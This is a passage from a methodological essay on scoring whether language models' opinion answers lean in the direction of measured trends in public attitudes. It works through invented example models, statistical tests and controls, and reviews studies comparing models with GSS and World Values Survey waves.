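$$\text{years ahead} = L\,\frac{d\cdot t}{t\cdot t}$$

The fraction is how many times the public would have to repeat its past change, on every item at once, to get as close as possible to the model, as measured by the sum of squared differences. Multiplying the fraction by the length of the period gives years. A negative result means the model is behind the public. The calculation assumes that every trend continues at its past pace, so the result describes the model's position and doesn't forecast when the public will get there.

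### Two models and six items

The table lists approximate changes on six GSS items between 2010 and 2024, each scored so that the liberal answer is the high end. The 2024 figures come from a mix of web questionnaires and interviews, so some of the change may be due to the new methods. Both models are invented.

| Liberal answer | Public in 2024 (%) | Change since 2010 | Model C's offset | Model D's offset |
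|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana should be legal | 68 | +20 | +15 | +25 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 60 | +16 | +15 | +20 |
| Premarital sex is not wrong | 65 | +12 | +15 | +15 |
| Opposes the death penalty | 40 | +8 | +15 | +10 |
| Women are suited to politics | 82 | +3 | +15 | +5 |
| Gun buyers should need a permit | 70 | −4 | +15 | −5 |

Model C is 15 points more liberal than the public on every issue. Model D differs more from the public on issues where opinion has moved further, and it is less liberal than the public on gun permits, where opinion has become more conservative. The next table gives their scores.

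| Score | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| Correlation | undefined | 0.999 |
| Regression slope | 0 | 1.23 |
| Regression intercept | 15 | 0.4 |
| Years ahead | 13.0 | 17.6 |

Model C has the same offset on every item, but its cosine is still high, at 0.75, because most of these trends were liberal. The squared cosine is the proportion of the squared offsets that a multiple of the trend can account for. It is 57 percent for Model C and 99.9 percent for Model D.

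Model C's 13 years come from the same calculation. Its difference $d$ is 15 on every item and the six changes in $t$ add up to 55, so $d\cdot t$ is 15 × 55 = 825. Dividing by $t\cdot t$, which is 889, gives 0.93, and 14 years times 0.93 is 13.0. But Model C is 10.5 years ahead on marijuana, 70 years ahead on women in politics and 52.5 years behind on gun permits, a spread that the single figure of 13 doesn't show. Model D is 17.5 years ahead on five of the items and 23 on the other, so one figure describes it well.

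The regression separates the two models more clearly. Model C's slope is zero because its offset doesn't grow with the trend, and its intercept of 15 is its uniform lean. Its correlation is undefined because its offsets don't vary, so the formula divides zero by zero. Model D's slope of 1.23 means its offset grows by 1.23 points for each additional point of trend, and its intercept is close to zero.

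The regression result depends on which answer is treated as the high end of each item. Reversing an item for both the public and the model changes the averages that correlation and regression use, but doesn't affect sign agreement, cosine similarity or years ahead. If opposition to gun permits became the high answer, the trend on that item would be +4 and Model C's offset would be −15. Model C's regression slope would then rise from 0 to 0.86, even though neither the model's opinions nor the public's had changed.

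An analyst who wants the intercept to absorb a liberal lean must therefore put the liberal answer at the high end of every item, perhaps using Hout's rule for classifying variables. Coding each item so that its trend is positive would prevent the intercept from absorbing that lean.

A few items can also dominate the score. Marijuana and abortion supply 74 percent of $t\cdot t$ in the example, so the years-ahead figure depends mostly on them. Also reporting sign agreement shows whether the model agrees with the trend on the other items.

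### The survey year a model matches best

Another approach is to compare the model with each past survey and find the closest one. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* did this with the OpinionQA alignment score, using 75 questions that appeared in all of waves 5, 6 and 7 of the World Values Survey.

The method is useful for a model that is behind the public. Suppose a model's offsets are half the size of the changes in the six-item example and opposite in sign, ranging from −10 on marijuana to +2 on gun permits. If opinion moved steadily, the model would match the public of 2017, and a calculation of years ahead would give −7.

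The method can't show how far a model is ahead of the latest survey, because the best match is never later than that survey. For example, models C and D would both match 2024 best.

The researchers kept a country only if a model's alignment score with it was within 0.02 of the score that the average of all the surveyed publics got with that country. They used the latest wave to make this selection, which may have made that wave more likely to come out as the best match.

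### Ceilings, floors and neutral answers

The possible offsets depend on where the public stands now, because a model's support can't exceed 100 percent. On the item about women in politics, where 82 percent of the public gives the liberal answer, the offset can't exceed +18, while on the death penalty it could reach +60. For some items, the public's current position also depends on the trend. If support for a policy rose from 60 to 95 percent, the trend would be +35, but a model could be at most 5 points ahead of the public.

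This problem is severe for models that always give the same answer. Suppose a model gives the liberal answer to all six items every time. Its offsets are then 32, 40, 35, 60, 18 and 30, which are the distances between the public and 100 percent. It gets a cosine of 0.76 and is rated 33 years ahead. Its regression slope is 0.37, which suggests some sensitivity to the trend, even though the model hasn't distinguished between items. On a different set of items, the same behaviour could produce a negative slope.

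Scoring refusals as neutral has a similar effect. If a model refused all six questions and an analyst recorded each refusal as 50 percent, the offsets would range from −32 on women in politics to +10 on the death penalty. The model would be scored as 10 years behind the public even though it expressed no opinion.

An analyst can calculate the scores of three artificial models, one always liberal, one always conservative and one always neutral, on the same items and check whether the real model's scores differ from all of them.

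Log-odds remove the limits of 0 and 100 percent but change what a uniform lean means. Model C's 15-point lean is 0.61 in log-odds on the death penalty (from 40 to 55 percent) and 1.96 on women in politics (from 82 to 97 percent). A model with equal offsets on one scale has unequal offsets on the other, so its regression slope can be zero on only one of them. Reporting results on both scales would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

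The usual correction for unanimous answers adds half a response to each count, so the offset depends partly on how many times researchers asked the question. A model that answers yes in 100 out of 100 draws gets log-odds of 5.3, while one that answers yes in 33 out of 33 gets 4.2.

### Error that enters both sides

The public's current average appears twice in the calculation. If $p_i$ is the latest survey result, $q_i$ the first one and $m_i$ the model's answer, then

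$$d_i = m_i - p_i, \qquad t_i = p_i - q_i$$

If the latest survey overstates support on an item by 3 points, the trend will be 3 points too high and the offset 3 points too low. If opinion hadn't changed and the model matched the public exactly, the analyst would record a trend of +3 and an offset of −3, and would conclude that the model leaned against the trend.

Across many items, this pushes the regression slope downwards. Let each survey result have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and let the true changes vary across items with variance $V$. If the model's offsets have no relationship to the trend, the expected slope is roughly

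$$b \approx \frac{-\sigma^2}{V + 2\sigma^2}$$

With a standard error of 2 points per survey result and true changes that vary as much as those in the six-item example, the slope would be about −0.06, which is negligible. If the true changes had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the slope would be −0.24. The bias lowers the slope, so it can't explain a positive one, but it can hide real agreement or make an unrelated model appear to move against the trend.

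When the latest survey is used for both the trend and the offset, its sampling error affects both. The analyst can avoid this by randomly dividing the respondents, using one half to estimate the trend and the other to calculate the offset. The two halves still share errors that affect all respondents, such as those caused by a change from interviews to web questionnaires. Estimating the trend up to 2018 and taking the current average from 2024 keeps the trend and offset from sharing those errors too, but the trend then leaves out changes since 2018.

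Fitting a line through all the rounds also helps, because it gives the latest round less influence. With the eight GSS rounds from 2010 to 2024, an error of 1 point in the last round changes the fitted fourteen-year trend by only 0.55 points.

### How wide should the interval be?

A score needs an interval that accounts for error in both the surveys and the model's answers. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. In each repetition, the analyst draws respondents with replacement from every survey round, keeping geographic clusters together, and estimates the trends again. The analyst also resamples the model's replies across question wordings and option orders, then recalculates the score. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the scores from a few thousand repetitions.

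Model D's figure of 17.6 years has a standard error of about 2.3 years if each survey result has a standard error of 1.5 points, each of the model's answers has one of 3 points, and the errors are independent. This gives an interval of roughly 13 to 22 years. Survey error alone would give about 14 to 21 years, so adding more replies from the model would narrow the interval only a little.

It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent. Libovický asked all his questions within one conversation and found that, in most setups, a model's answers were more strongly related to one another across runs than people's answers were. In that design, the analyst should resample whole conversations, because resampling single answers would make the interval too narrow.

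The difference between two models' scores needs its own interval, because errors in the survey affect both scores. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew 200 resamples of their human respondents and of the profiles they gave to the models, and used the same resamples for every model. They used these to calculate intervals for the differences between models. The same approach would work for directional agreement.

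The interval also depends on whether the conclusion is about these six items or public attitudes in general. If it is about public attitudes in general, the analyst should resample the items as well, because a different questionnaire would have included different ones.

### Could the score be due to chance?

A permutation test compares the actual score with the scores that would result if the trends had no connection to the items. The analyst keeps the model's offsets in place, shuffles the trends among the items and recalculates the score for each arrangement. The p-value is the proportion of arrangements with a score at least as high as the actual score.

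Six items can be arranged in 720 ways. Model D's offsets are in the same order as the trends, so no other arrangement scores as high and the p-value is 1/720, or about 0.0014. Model C has the same offset on every item, so every arrangement gives it a cosine of 0.75 and the p-value is 1. As with the regression, this test works only if the liberal answer is at the high end of every item's scale.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a similar test when comparing how strongly each survey question reflected a common factor in people's answers and in models' answers. Their measure, Tucker's φ, has the same formula as cosine similarity and can be high just because most of the numbers being compared are positive. On a scale of engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models scored no better than shuffled items would.

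Another test randomly reverses the signs of the offsets instead of moving the trends. Six items have 64 combinations of signs, and 3 of them score at least as high as Model C's actual offsets. The p-value is 0.047, so Model C would pass at the usual 5 percent level. The result rules out a model whose offsets are equally likely to point either way, but it doesn't rule out a uniform lean.

Both tests give p-values that are too small if they treat related items as independent. The GSS has several questions on abortion, for example, and public opinion on them tends to move together. A model that supports abortion rights in one case will probably support them in others, so counting each question separately overstates the evidence.

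Suppose a model agrees with the trend on 21 of 30 items. If the items were independent, a model guessing at random would do at least that well about 2 percent of the time. But if the 30 items covered six subjects and agreement within each subject had a correlation of 0.6, they would carry about as much information as nine independent items. A model guessing at random would agree on at least six of nine, a similar proportion, about a quarter of the time.

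A simple solution is to average the offsets and trends within each subject and then shuffle the subjects. In the six-item example, an analyst might group abortion with premarital sex, group the death penalty with gun permits, and treat marijuana and women in politics as separate subjects. These four subjects can be arranged in only 24 ways. Model D's average offsets are still in the same order as the average trends, but its p-value rises from 0.0014 to 1/24, or 0.042. That is the lowest p-value possible with four subjects, so a convincing test needs many subjects as well as many items.

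A permutation test also doesn't correct for an analyst who tries several methods and reports the best result. With ten independent combinations of prompt, scale and score, a model with no real agreement would have a 40 percent chance of passing at least one test at the 5 percent level. As with the choice of period, the analyst should choose the main combination and the grouping of items in advance, and report the results from the other combinations as well.

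## How should items with no clear trend be handled?

Sign agreement needs a plus or a minus for every item, but surveys often don't show a clear direction. Public opinion may have barely changed, the surveys may be too small to show which way it went, or it may have risen and then fallen. The fitted slope can be close to zero in all three cases, but a flat item is useful as a control, a noisy item needs more data, and an item that rose and fell needs to be measured over a different period.

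### Items with too much noise

Suppose support for a policy was 48 percent in one survey and 51 percent in a later one, with 1,500 respondents in each. The standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.52}{1500}+\frac{0.51\times 0.49}{1500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.6 to +6.6, so the data fit a small fall as well as a rise, and the analyst shouldn't score the sign. The clustering of the sample would widen the interval further.

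GSS rounds were about this size before 1994. Many later rounds had about 3,000 people, and with that sample a change of 3 points would be just large enough to classify as a rise or a fall. It would be too small for the many items that only two thirds of the sample answer.

Scoring items with no clear trend pulls the result towards chance. If a model leans with the trend on 90 percent of the items where opinion really moved, but a third of the trend signs in the test are pure noise, its expected score is about 77 percent. The bias is worse when the trend and the offset share the latest survey's error. If opinion on an item never changed, the model matches the public exactly, and the two surveys are equally noisy, the offset and the trend will have the same sign only a quarter of the time.

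The lack of a significant trend often just means a lack of data, so it doesn't show that an item is flat. Duchon (1981), in *An Evaluation of Trends in GSS Items*, sorted 233 items by the shape of their trend, using results from the GSS and, where possible, other national surveys. Of the items with three to seven results, 46.7 percent counted as constant, compared with only 3.2 percent of those with eight or more. Adding the 1980 survey moved 19 items out of the constant group and only 4 into it.

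### How to show that an item is flat

A survey can show that any change in opinion was too small to matter, though not that it was exactly zero. Lakens (2017) explains the usual procedure in *Equivalence Tests*. The analyst decides in advance on the smallest change that would matter, say 5 points, and then tests separately whether the data rule out a rise or a fall of at least that size. The item counts as flat if both results are significant at the 5 percent level, which happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5.

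Combining this with an ordinary test of whether the change differs from zero gives four possible results.

| | Interval lies within the bounds | Interval crosses a bound |
|---|---|---|
| Change differs from zero | Real but too small to matter | Trend with a clear sign |
| Change doesn't differ from zero | Flat | Undetermined |

The undetermined items are the noisy ones. Isager's *TST Tutorial* describes a related method called three-sided testing, which tests whether a change lies below, within or above the bounds. This method is stricter about trends because a rise must be clearly larger than the upper bound, not just clearly above zero.

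Showing that an item is flat takes a lot of data. For a share near 50 percent, 5 points is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and Lakens calculates that a test with bounds of that size needs 1,713 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a flat item is flat. A pair of typical GSS rounds from before 1994 would have slightly too few people. Halving the bounds roughly quadruples the required sample. Wider bounds need fewer people, but an analyst who set them at 10 points could treat a real 8-point trend as flat.

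### Items that rose and fell

A straight line can miss a large change. Davis (2009), in *On the Shapes of Social Change*, measured how straight each trend was by correlating the average answer in each round with the survey year and squaring the result. A perfectly straight trend scores 1. The median score was 0.56 across the variables he examined from 1972 to 2006. The death penalty item scored 0.02, even though it was among the 25 variables that differed most between years, so an analyst who looked only at its slope would have classed it as flat.

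*Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* (2026) finds that American attitudes to abortion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and more conservative again around 2000. They have since gradually become more liberal, and 2022 was the most liberal point in the series. Abortion can therefore supply both an item with little net change over fifty years and one of the fastest-moving items since 2010.

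Splitting the period recovers these trends, as it did for marijuana. But a model has only one current answer, so only the latest part of the period can show whether the model leans the way opinion is now moving.

Splitting a series into shorter periods makes the slope estimates less precise. With evenly spaced rounds and the same scatter around the line, halving the period makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times larger. Splitting also lets the analyst pick a convenient start year for each item. Using the same start year for every item prevents this, although no single year will suit every series equally well.

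An item on which public support rose and then fell also makes a bad control. For example, a model that opposes the death penalty more than the public does is leaning in the direction public opinion has moved since the mid-1990s. Treating the item as flat would count this as evidence of a uniform lean.

### Dropping, weighting or shrinking

The simplest remedy for noisy items is to drop every item whose change is smaller than a threshold. This is easy to explain, but it discards data and can make the remaining items less varied. In the six-item example, a threshold of 5 points would remove women in politics (+3) and gun permits (−4). Models C and D would then both agree with the trend on all four remaining items. Their signs differed only on gun permits, so dropping that item would hide the difference between a model that follows the trends and one that just leans liberal.

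Weighting by precision keeps every item but gives more influence to those whose trends are measured more precisely. The usual weight is $1/s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the standard error of the trend on item $i$. An item with a standard error of 1.5 points counts four times as much as one with a standard error of 3. Precision weighting works badly for sign agreement, because a flat item that NORC has asked thirty times would count for more than a fast-moving item asked four times, even though the flat item's sign means nothing. It makes more sense in a regression, where a precisely measured flat item helps estimate how far the model leans when there is no trend.

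Shrinking reduces each estimated change according to how noisy it is:

$$\tilde t_i = \frac{V}{V+s_i^2}\,t_i$$

Here $V$ is the average squared true change. If a typical true change is 8 points, $V$ is 64. An estimated rise of 10 points becomes 9.4 if its standard error is 2, and 6.4 if its standard error is 6. This shrinkage stops a few badly measured items from dominating the cosine or the regression. It doesn't help with sign agreement, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

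Duchon's results suggest that some shrinking is sensible, because noise tends to exaggerate slopes in short series. When the 1980 survey was added, the estimated slope became less steep for 76 percent of items with fewer than eight results and for 67 percent of the others. Duchon thought social change might be slowing down, but many of the slopes in short series would have become less steep with more data even if the pace of change had stayed the same.

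The analyst must also shrink trend estimates towards zero. Many statistical packages instead shrink them towards the average trend by default. Most GSS trends have been liberal, so this default would give a poorly measured item a liberal trend based on the other items. A model with a uniform liberal lean would then get credit for matching that trend.

### Why the rule has to come first

Any of these rules can produce a false result if the analyst chooses it after seeing the model's answers. Suppose a test has 40 items, half of them with doubtful trends, and the model's answers are unrelated to the trends. The answers match the trends on 20 items, as chance would predict. The analyst then drops the ten doubtful items on which the model disagreed, judging their trends too uncertain. The model now agrees on 20 of 30. A fair coin would do that well only about 5 percent of the time, so the result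 looks significant.

This can happen without dishonesty, because people look for problems with an item after a mismatch but have no reason to after a match. Trying several thresholds and reporting the best score has the same effect.

The solution is to sort the items using survey data alone, and to publish the list and the bounds before asking the model anything.

### Flat items as controls

Items with no clear trend can't show whether a model leans in the direction of a trend, but they can show whether it also leans on subjects where public opinion hasn't moved. If the model is as far from the public on those subjects as on ones where opinion has moved, the trend doesn't explain the lean.

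Epidemiologists call this kind of check a negative control. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) describe it in *Negative Controls* as a way to detect bias in studies without random assignment. Suppose vaccinated people die less often in winter than unvaccinated people. If they also break fewer bones, which the vaccine can't prevent, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with, and the vaccine may account for less of the difference in deaths than it appears to. Political scientists and economists use similar checks, called placebo tests.

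Two more GSS items can serve as controls for Models C and D. Between 2010 and 2024, approval of the ban on requiring prayer in public schools rose from 44 to 46 percent, and the share of people who call themselves liberal was 29 percent in both years. With 1,500 respondents in each survey and simple random sampling, liberal identification easily passes the 5-point test for flatness. School prayer only just passes, with an interval from −1.0 to just under +5.0, and would fail if the calculation allowed for clustering, but it is close enough to use as an illustration.

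Suppose Model C is 15 points more liberal than the public on both, as on everything else, and Model D is 3 points more liberal on school prayer and 1 point more on liberal identification. The difference in lean is the average offset on the items that moved in a liberal direction minus the average offset on the flat ones:

$$\text{difference in lean} = \bar d_{\text{moving}} - \bar d_{\text{flat}}$$

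The item on women in politics belongs in neither group, because its 3-point change doesn't clearly exceed sampling error once the analyst allows for clustering. The 4-point fall on gun permits is only slightly clearer.

| Items | Model C's average offset | Model D's average offset |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal trend (marijuana, abortion, premarital sex, death penalty) | +15 | +17.5 |
| Nearly flat (school prayer, liberal identification) | +15 | +2 |
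| Conservative trend (gun permits) | +15 | −5 |
| Difference in lean, liberal trend minus flat | 0 | +15.5 |

Model C's lean is the same whether or not public opinion moved, so its agreement with the liberal trends isn't evidence that it follows them. Model D leans much further on items where opinion moved.

Two flat items are too few controls for a meaningful significance test. With four liberal-trend items and two flat ones, there are only 15 ways to choose which two of the six count as flat, so a permutation test could never give a p-value below 1/15, or about 0.067. With six flat items and twelve moving ones, there would be 18,564 ways.

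The choice of controls matters as much as their number. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that epidemiologists use. The control must have no causal link to the thing under study, and it must be open to the same biases. The paper cites a review of 184 papers, only 4.3 percent of which explained why the control should share the bias.

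A control item for a trend test must be flat but also politically divisive, because a liberal lean may not affect answers to a neutral question. Some of the most stable GSS items, such as general happiness and belief in life after death, are therefore poor controls for a political lean. Hout's list of items that barely changed also includes gun regulation and one form of the question on help for the poor, which are much better controls. The analyst still has to check that each item stayed flat during the test period. Abortion, for example, is on Hout's list but has moved 16 points since 2010.

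Liberal identification has a different weakness. A model might decline to call itself liberal, or choose "moderate", while giving liberal answers on policy. Its small offset on that item would then understate its lean on the policy items.

The controls should also resemble the moving items in how many people currently give the liberal answer. A model that always gives the liberal answer treats every item alike, yet its average offset is 42 points on the four items with a liberal trend and 62.5 on the two controls. Its difference in lean of about −21 arises only because fewer people give the liberal answer on the controls, but it could be mistaken for a lean concentrated on flat items.

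Bots and colleagues also warn that opposing biases can cancel out. If a model were 20 points more liberal than the public on school prayer and 20 points less likely to call itself liberal, its average offset on the controls would be zero. Reporting each control separately would show both differences.

### Conservative trends and items with no political side

Items that moved in a conservative direction provide a harder test than flat ones, because a model that always leans liberal gets them wrong. One way to use them is to calculate sign agreement separately for liberal and conservative trends and average the two rates. Across the original six items, Model C matches all five liberal trends but not the conservative one, so it scores 50 percent, while Model D scores 100 percent. Any model that leans the same way on every item scores 50 percent, regardless of how many of the trends were liberal.

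The drawback is that conservative trends are scarce. The gun permits item alone determines half of each model's score here, and sampling error could account for much of that item's 4-point fall. A longer or more international list would help. For example, support for equal rights for immigrants fell in the worldwide profile that Strimling and colleagues compiled.

Items without a political side are more common, making up about a quarter of the opinions in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*. A liberal lean wouldn't favor either answer on these items, so a model that matches their trends well over half the time must do so for some other reason.

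That reason could be a different uniform lean, such as a kindly view of human nature. Between 2010 and 2024, the share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 33 to 25 percent, while the share who said that most people try to be fair rose from 38 to 46 percent. Neither answer is obviously liberal, and the survey's new methods may explain part of both changes. A model with a kindly view of human nature would agree with the trend on fairness and disagree with the trend on trust, so including both items prevents it from scoring higher because of that view alone.

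### Controlling for the gap between liberals and conservatives

Some models may lean further on issues that divide liberals from conservatives more sharply. Comparing flat and moving items won't fully deal with this if the moving items are also more divisive. A regression can include the political gap directly:

$$d_i = b\,t_i + c\,h_i + e_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the model's offset, $t_i$ is the trend, and $h_i$ is the percentage of liberals who give the high answer minus the percentage of conservatives who do. The coefficient $b$ measures how far the model leans with the trend among items with the same political gap, and $c$ measures how far it leans towards liberals. The regression has no intercept, so the results don't depend on which answer counts as high.

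This example uses the original six items plus school prayer. It excludes liberal identification because that item defines the groups. The invented gaps are 30 points on marijuana, 45 on abortion, 35 on premarital sex, 40 on the death penalty, 10 on women in politics, 30 on gun permits and 30 on school prayer. Model E, a third invented model, has an offset equal to 40 percent of the gap on every item, regardless of the trend.

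| | Trend coefficient without the control | Trend coefficient with the control | Coefficient on the political gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| Model D | 1.26 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| Model E | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Without the control, all three models seem to be close to one full period ahead of the public. With it, only Model D does.

The control works here because some of the divisive items hardly moved. If the gaps were proportional to the trends, we couldn't tell from the regression which one the model was following. The standard error of $b$ grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity between the trends and the gaps. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.78 and the standard error is 1.6 times larger than if the two were unrelated. At 0.95 it would be 3.2 times larger, and a real tendency to follow the trend could easily fail to reach significance.

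Holding the gap between liberals and conservatives constant would remove some of the agreement that the test is meant to detect, and adding more items wouldn't solve this problem. Hout notes that liberals tended to adopt new or more inclusive views before conservatives did. When an opinion spreads in that order, it opens a gap between the groups, so the gap is partly a product of the trend. A model that was ahead of the public on such an issue would therefore give much the same answers as today's liberals.

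Political gaps also change quickly. In the GSS, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to accept same-sex relations in 2018 and 35 points more likely in 2024, although the survey methods changed in between. An analyst who used the 2024 gap would remove more of the model's lean on that item than one who used the 2018 gap. Using the gap from the start of the period is safer, because later changes in opinion can't have caused it. Adjusting for that gap may still remove real signal, since it could be an early stage of the same trend.

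The analyst should therefore report the trend coefficient both with and without the control. If the coefficient stays well above zero either way, as Model D's does, a liberal lean is an unlikely explanation. If it disappears with the control, the model may simply lean liberal, or the trends and the gaps may overlap too much to separate their effects. The best way to distinguish these two possibilities is to use items that divide liberals from conservatives but show no trend, and items that show a trend but don't divide them.

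## What have studies of language models found?

No published study seems to have compared a language model's own answers with measured trends in public attitudes, question by question, but research on models and surveys is growing so fast that one could easily be missed. Two studies come close by comparing models with several waves of the World Values Survey. Both ask models how other people would answer, so they test the models' descriptions of the public. Other studies measure something closer to a model's own answers but compare it with public opinion at only one date.

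### Which wave do models match best?

Liu, Kaneko and Chu, in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to see which period's opinions they reflect. They started with the roughly 259 questions in wave 7 and dropped those they judged unsuitable for a model, such as factual questions and questions about the respondent's past year. This left 144 opinion items, 75 of which were also in waves 5 and 6. Including wave 4 would have left only 48.

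In their basic prompt, they asked the model what percentage of people would choose each option, based on its "understanding of how humans may respond", without naming a country or year. They compared these percentages with each country's results using the OpinionQA alignment score.

For each model, the researchers kept only the countries where the model's wave 7 score was within 0.02 of the score for the average of all the surveyed publics. They chose that margin so that each model would have at least five countries. Three models still had fewer, and the researchers left them out of the comparison over time.

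The main result covers GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and an appendix covers the other three models. On average, the models matched the latest wave best, and their scores varied least between countries in that wave. The two main models were compared with different sets of countries. The analysis kept Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay for GPT-5, and Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States for DeepSeek-R1.

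Choosing countries by their wave 7 scores could produce this result on its own. Suppose a model has these alignment scores with two countries, and the average public has a score of 0.89 with both in wave 7.

| | Wave 5 | Wave 6 | Wave 7 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Country B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | No |
| Average of both | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | |

Across the two countries, the model matches recent opinion no better than older opinion, but the filter keeps only the country where it happens to match recent opinion better. The real filter is probably biased in the same direction. Most models fit most countries less well than the average public does, so the filter mainly removes countries with low wave 7 scores. It also removes any country that a model fits more than 0.02 better than the average public does, which has the opposite effect. Choosing the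 countries by their wave 5 scores, or reporting every country, would show how much the filter matters.

The models can also describe individual countries better than these answers do. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu told GPT-5 to answer as someone from Germany, its alignment with Germany rose from 0.883 to 0.913. Their study shows which period's public a model's description of people in general most resembles, so it answers a version of the question about describing, rather than leaning or forecasting.

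### Forty countries as paths on a map

Daryani and colleagues used three kinds of prompt to test whether models can describe changes in attitudes. They reported results for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus in September 2026.

| Population named in the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "A population of adults" | A baseline with no country or year |
| Adults living in Argentina | Where the model places the country when the prompt gives no date |
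| Adults living in Argentina in 2017 | Whether the model's placement moves from survey to survey as the country did |

The researchers asked each model every question ten times and averaged the percentages it gave. They then converted the answers of models and publics into positions on a version of the Inglehart-Welzel map that weights every component of an axis equally. For scale, countries lie 0.40 units from the centre of this map on average.

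A country with three or four surveys traces a path across the map. Its net displacement is the straight-line distance from its first position to its last, and its total path length is the sum of the steps between surveys. Dividing one by the other gives the path's straightness:

$$\text{straightness} = \frac{\text{net displacement}}{\text{total path length}}$$

Suppose a country moves 0.20 units towards self-expression and then 0.15 units back. Its path is 0.35 units long but its net displacement is 0.05, so its straightness is 0.14. The turn angle measures how sharply the path bends at a survey. It is 0° if the country keeps moving in the same direction and 180° if it reverses, as this one does.

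Daryani and colleagues used these measures to sort the countries before looking at how well the models described them. They classified a country as stable if its path was shorter than 0.13 units per decade. For the rest, they resampled the survey respondents 2,000 times to get an interval for straightness. They classified a country as directional if the whole interval was above 0.7, a candidate for reversal if it was all below 0.5, and ambiguous otherwise.

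A right-angle turn also lowers straightness, so they checked how far each of the seven candidates had turned. All seven had turned by at least 129°. But Vietnam's path was almost perfectly straight on a separate pair of value indices developed by Christian Welzel, so they moved Vietnam to the ambiguous group.

| Class | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 4 | Colombia, Cyprus, Philippines, Russia |
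| Directional | 10 | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
| Reversing | 6 | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| Ambiguous | 20 | Includes Australia, China, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States |

Half of the countries are ambiguous, even though all have at least three surveys of about a thousand or more respondents each. Three or four surveys are often too few to tell a steady trend from a wandering one. Which countries count as stable also depends heavily on the cutoff. Raising it from 0.13 to 0.16 would add eight countries to the stable group, including Japan from the reversing group and Brazil, the Netherlands and Serbia from the directional one.

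### Placing countries in the present

When a prompt named a country, all four models placed it fairly close to its position in its latest survey. Their average errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.24 units, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country. The average error was smallest for Iran, at 0.09, and largest for Thailand, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five with the largest errors.

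| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from latest survey | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Countries placed closest to their latest survey | 56% | 36% | 42% | 58% |
| Average lag in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Change recovered in directional countries | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Movement in stable countries (surveys: 0.097) | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.170 | 0.145 |
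| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The second and third rows cover the 36 countries that weren't stable. Daryani and colleagues had each model place these countries without giving a date in the prompt. For each country, they found the survey closest to the model's placement and counted how many years it was behind the latest one. Averaged over the 36 countries, every model's placements were closer to the latest survey than to any earlier one. This agrees with Liu, Kaneko and Chu, and Daryani and colleagues hadn't filtered out the countries that the models fitted badly. But the difference was tiny for Claude, whose placements were on average 0.180 units from the latest survey and 0.184 from the one before.

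The lags of 4.5 to 7 years are hard to interpret. They are measured from each country's latest survey, so an inaccurate placement can make a model look behind a country but never ahead of it. Picking one of each country's surveys at random would hit the latest about 30 percent of the time and produce an average lag of roughly eight years. Claude did only slightly better, while Gemini and Qwen did clearly better, which is some evidence that their placements reflect recent surveys more than old ones. A seven-year lag doesn't show that a model's picture of a country is seven years old, because the placements may be too inaccurate to match to a particular year.

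The single lag figure also combines two axes on which the models made different errors. Qwen, GPT and Claude described countries as more self-expressive than the latest surveys did, by 0.118, 0.085 and 0.043 units respectively. Claude, GPT and Gemini described them as more traditional than the surveys did, by just under 0.05 units. Most of the 40 countries had been moving towards both self-expression and secular values, so Claude and GPT were ahead of the surveys on self-expression but behind them on secular values.

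Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt hardly helped, changing the average distance from that survey by less than 0.01 units for every model. This test is fairly easy to fail, because naming a recent year should have little effect on a model that already answers for the present.

### Describing change

Daryani and colleagues studied change by asking the models about each country in each of its survey years and comparing the model's path with the real one. The models usually got the general direction right. The angle between the model's overall movement and the country's was less than 90° for 83 to 92 percent of the 36 moving countries, and less than 45° for 50 to 69 percent.

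In the ten directional countries, the models recovered a median of between 45 and 68 percent of the real movement. Across all 36 moving countries, Claude and GPT fell clearly short of the full distance, but the intervals for Gemini and Qwen included it. The ten directional countries provide the better test because net displacement is a poor measure of change when a country's path bends.

In the four stable countries, the models instead described 16 to 75 percent more change than the surveys recorded. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but a model that shifted every country by a similar, modest amount would produce this pattern of too little change in fast-changing countries and too much in stable ones.

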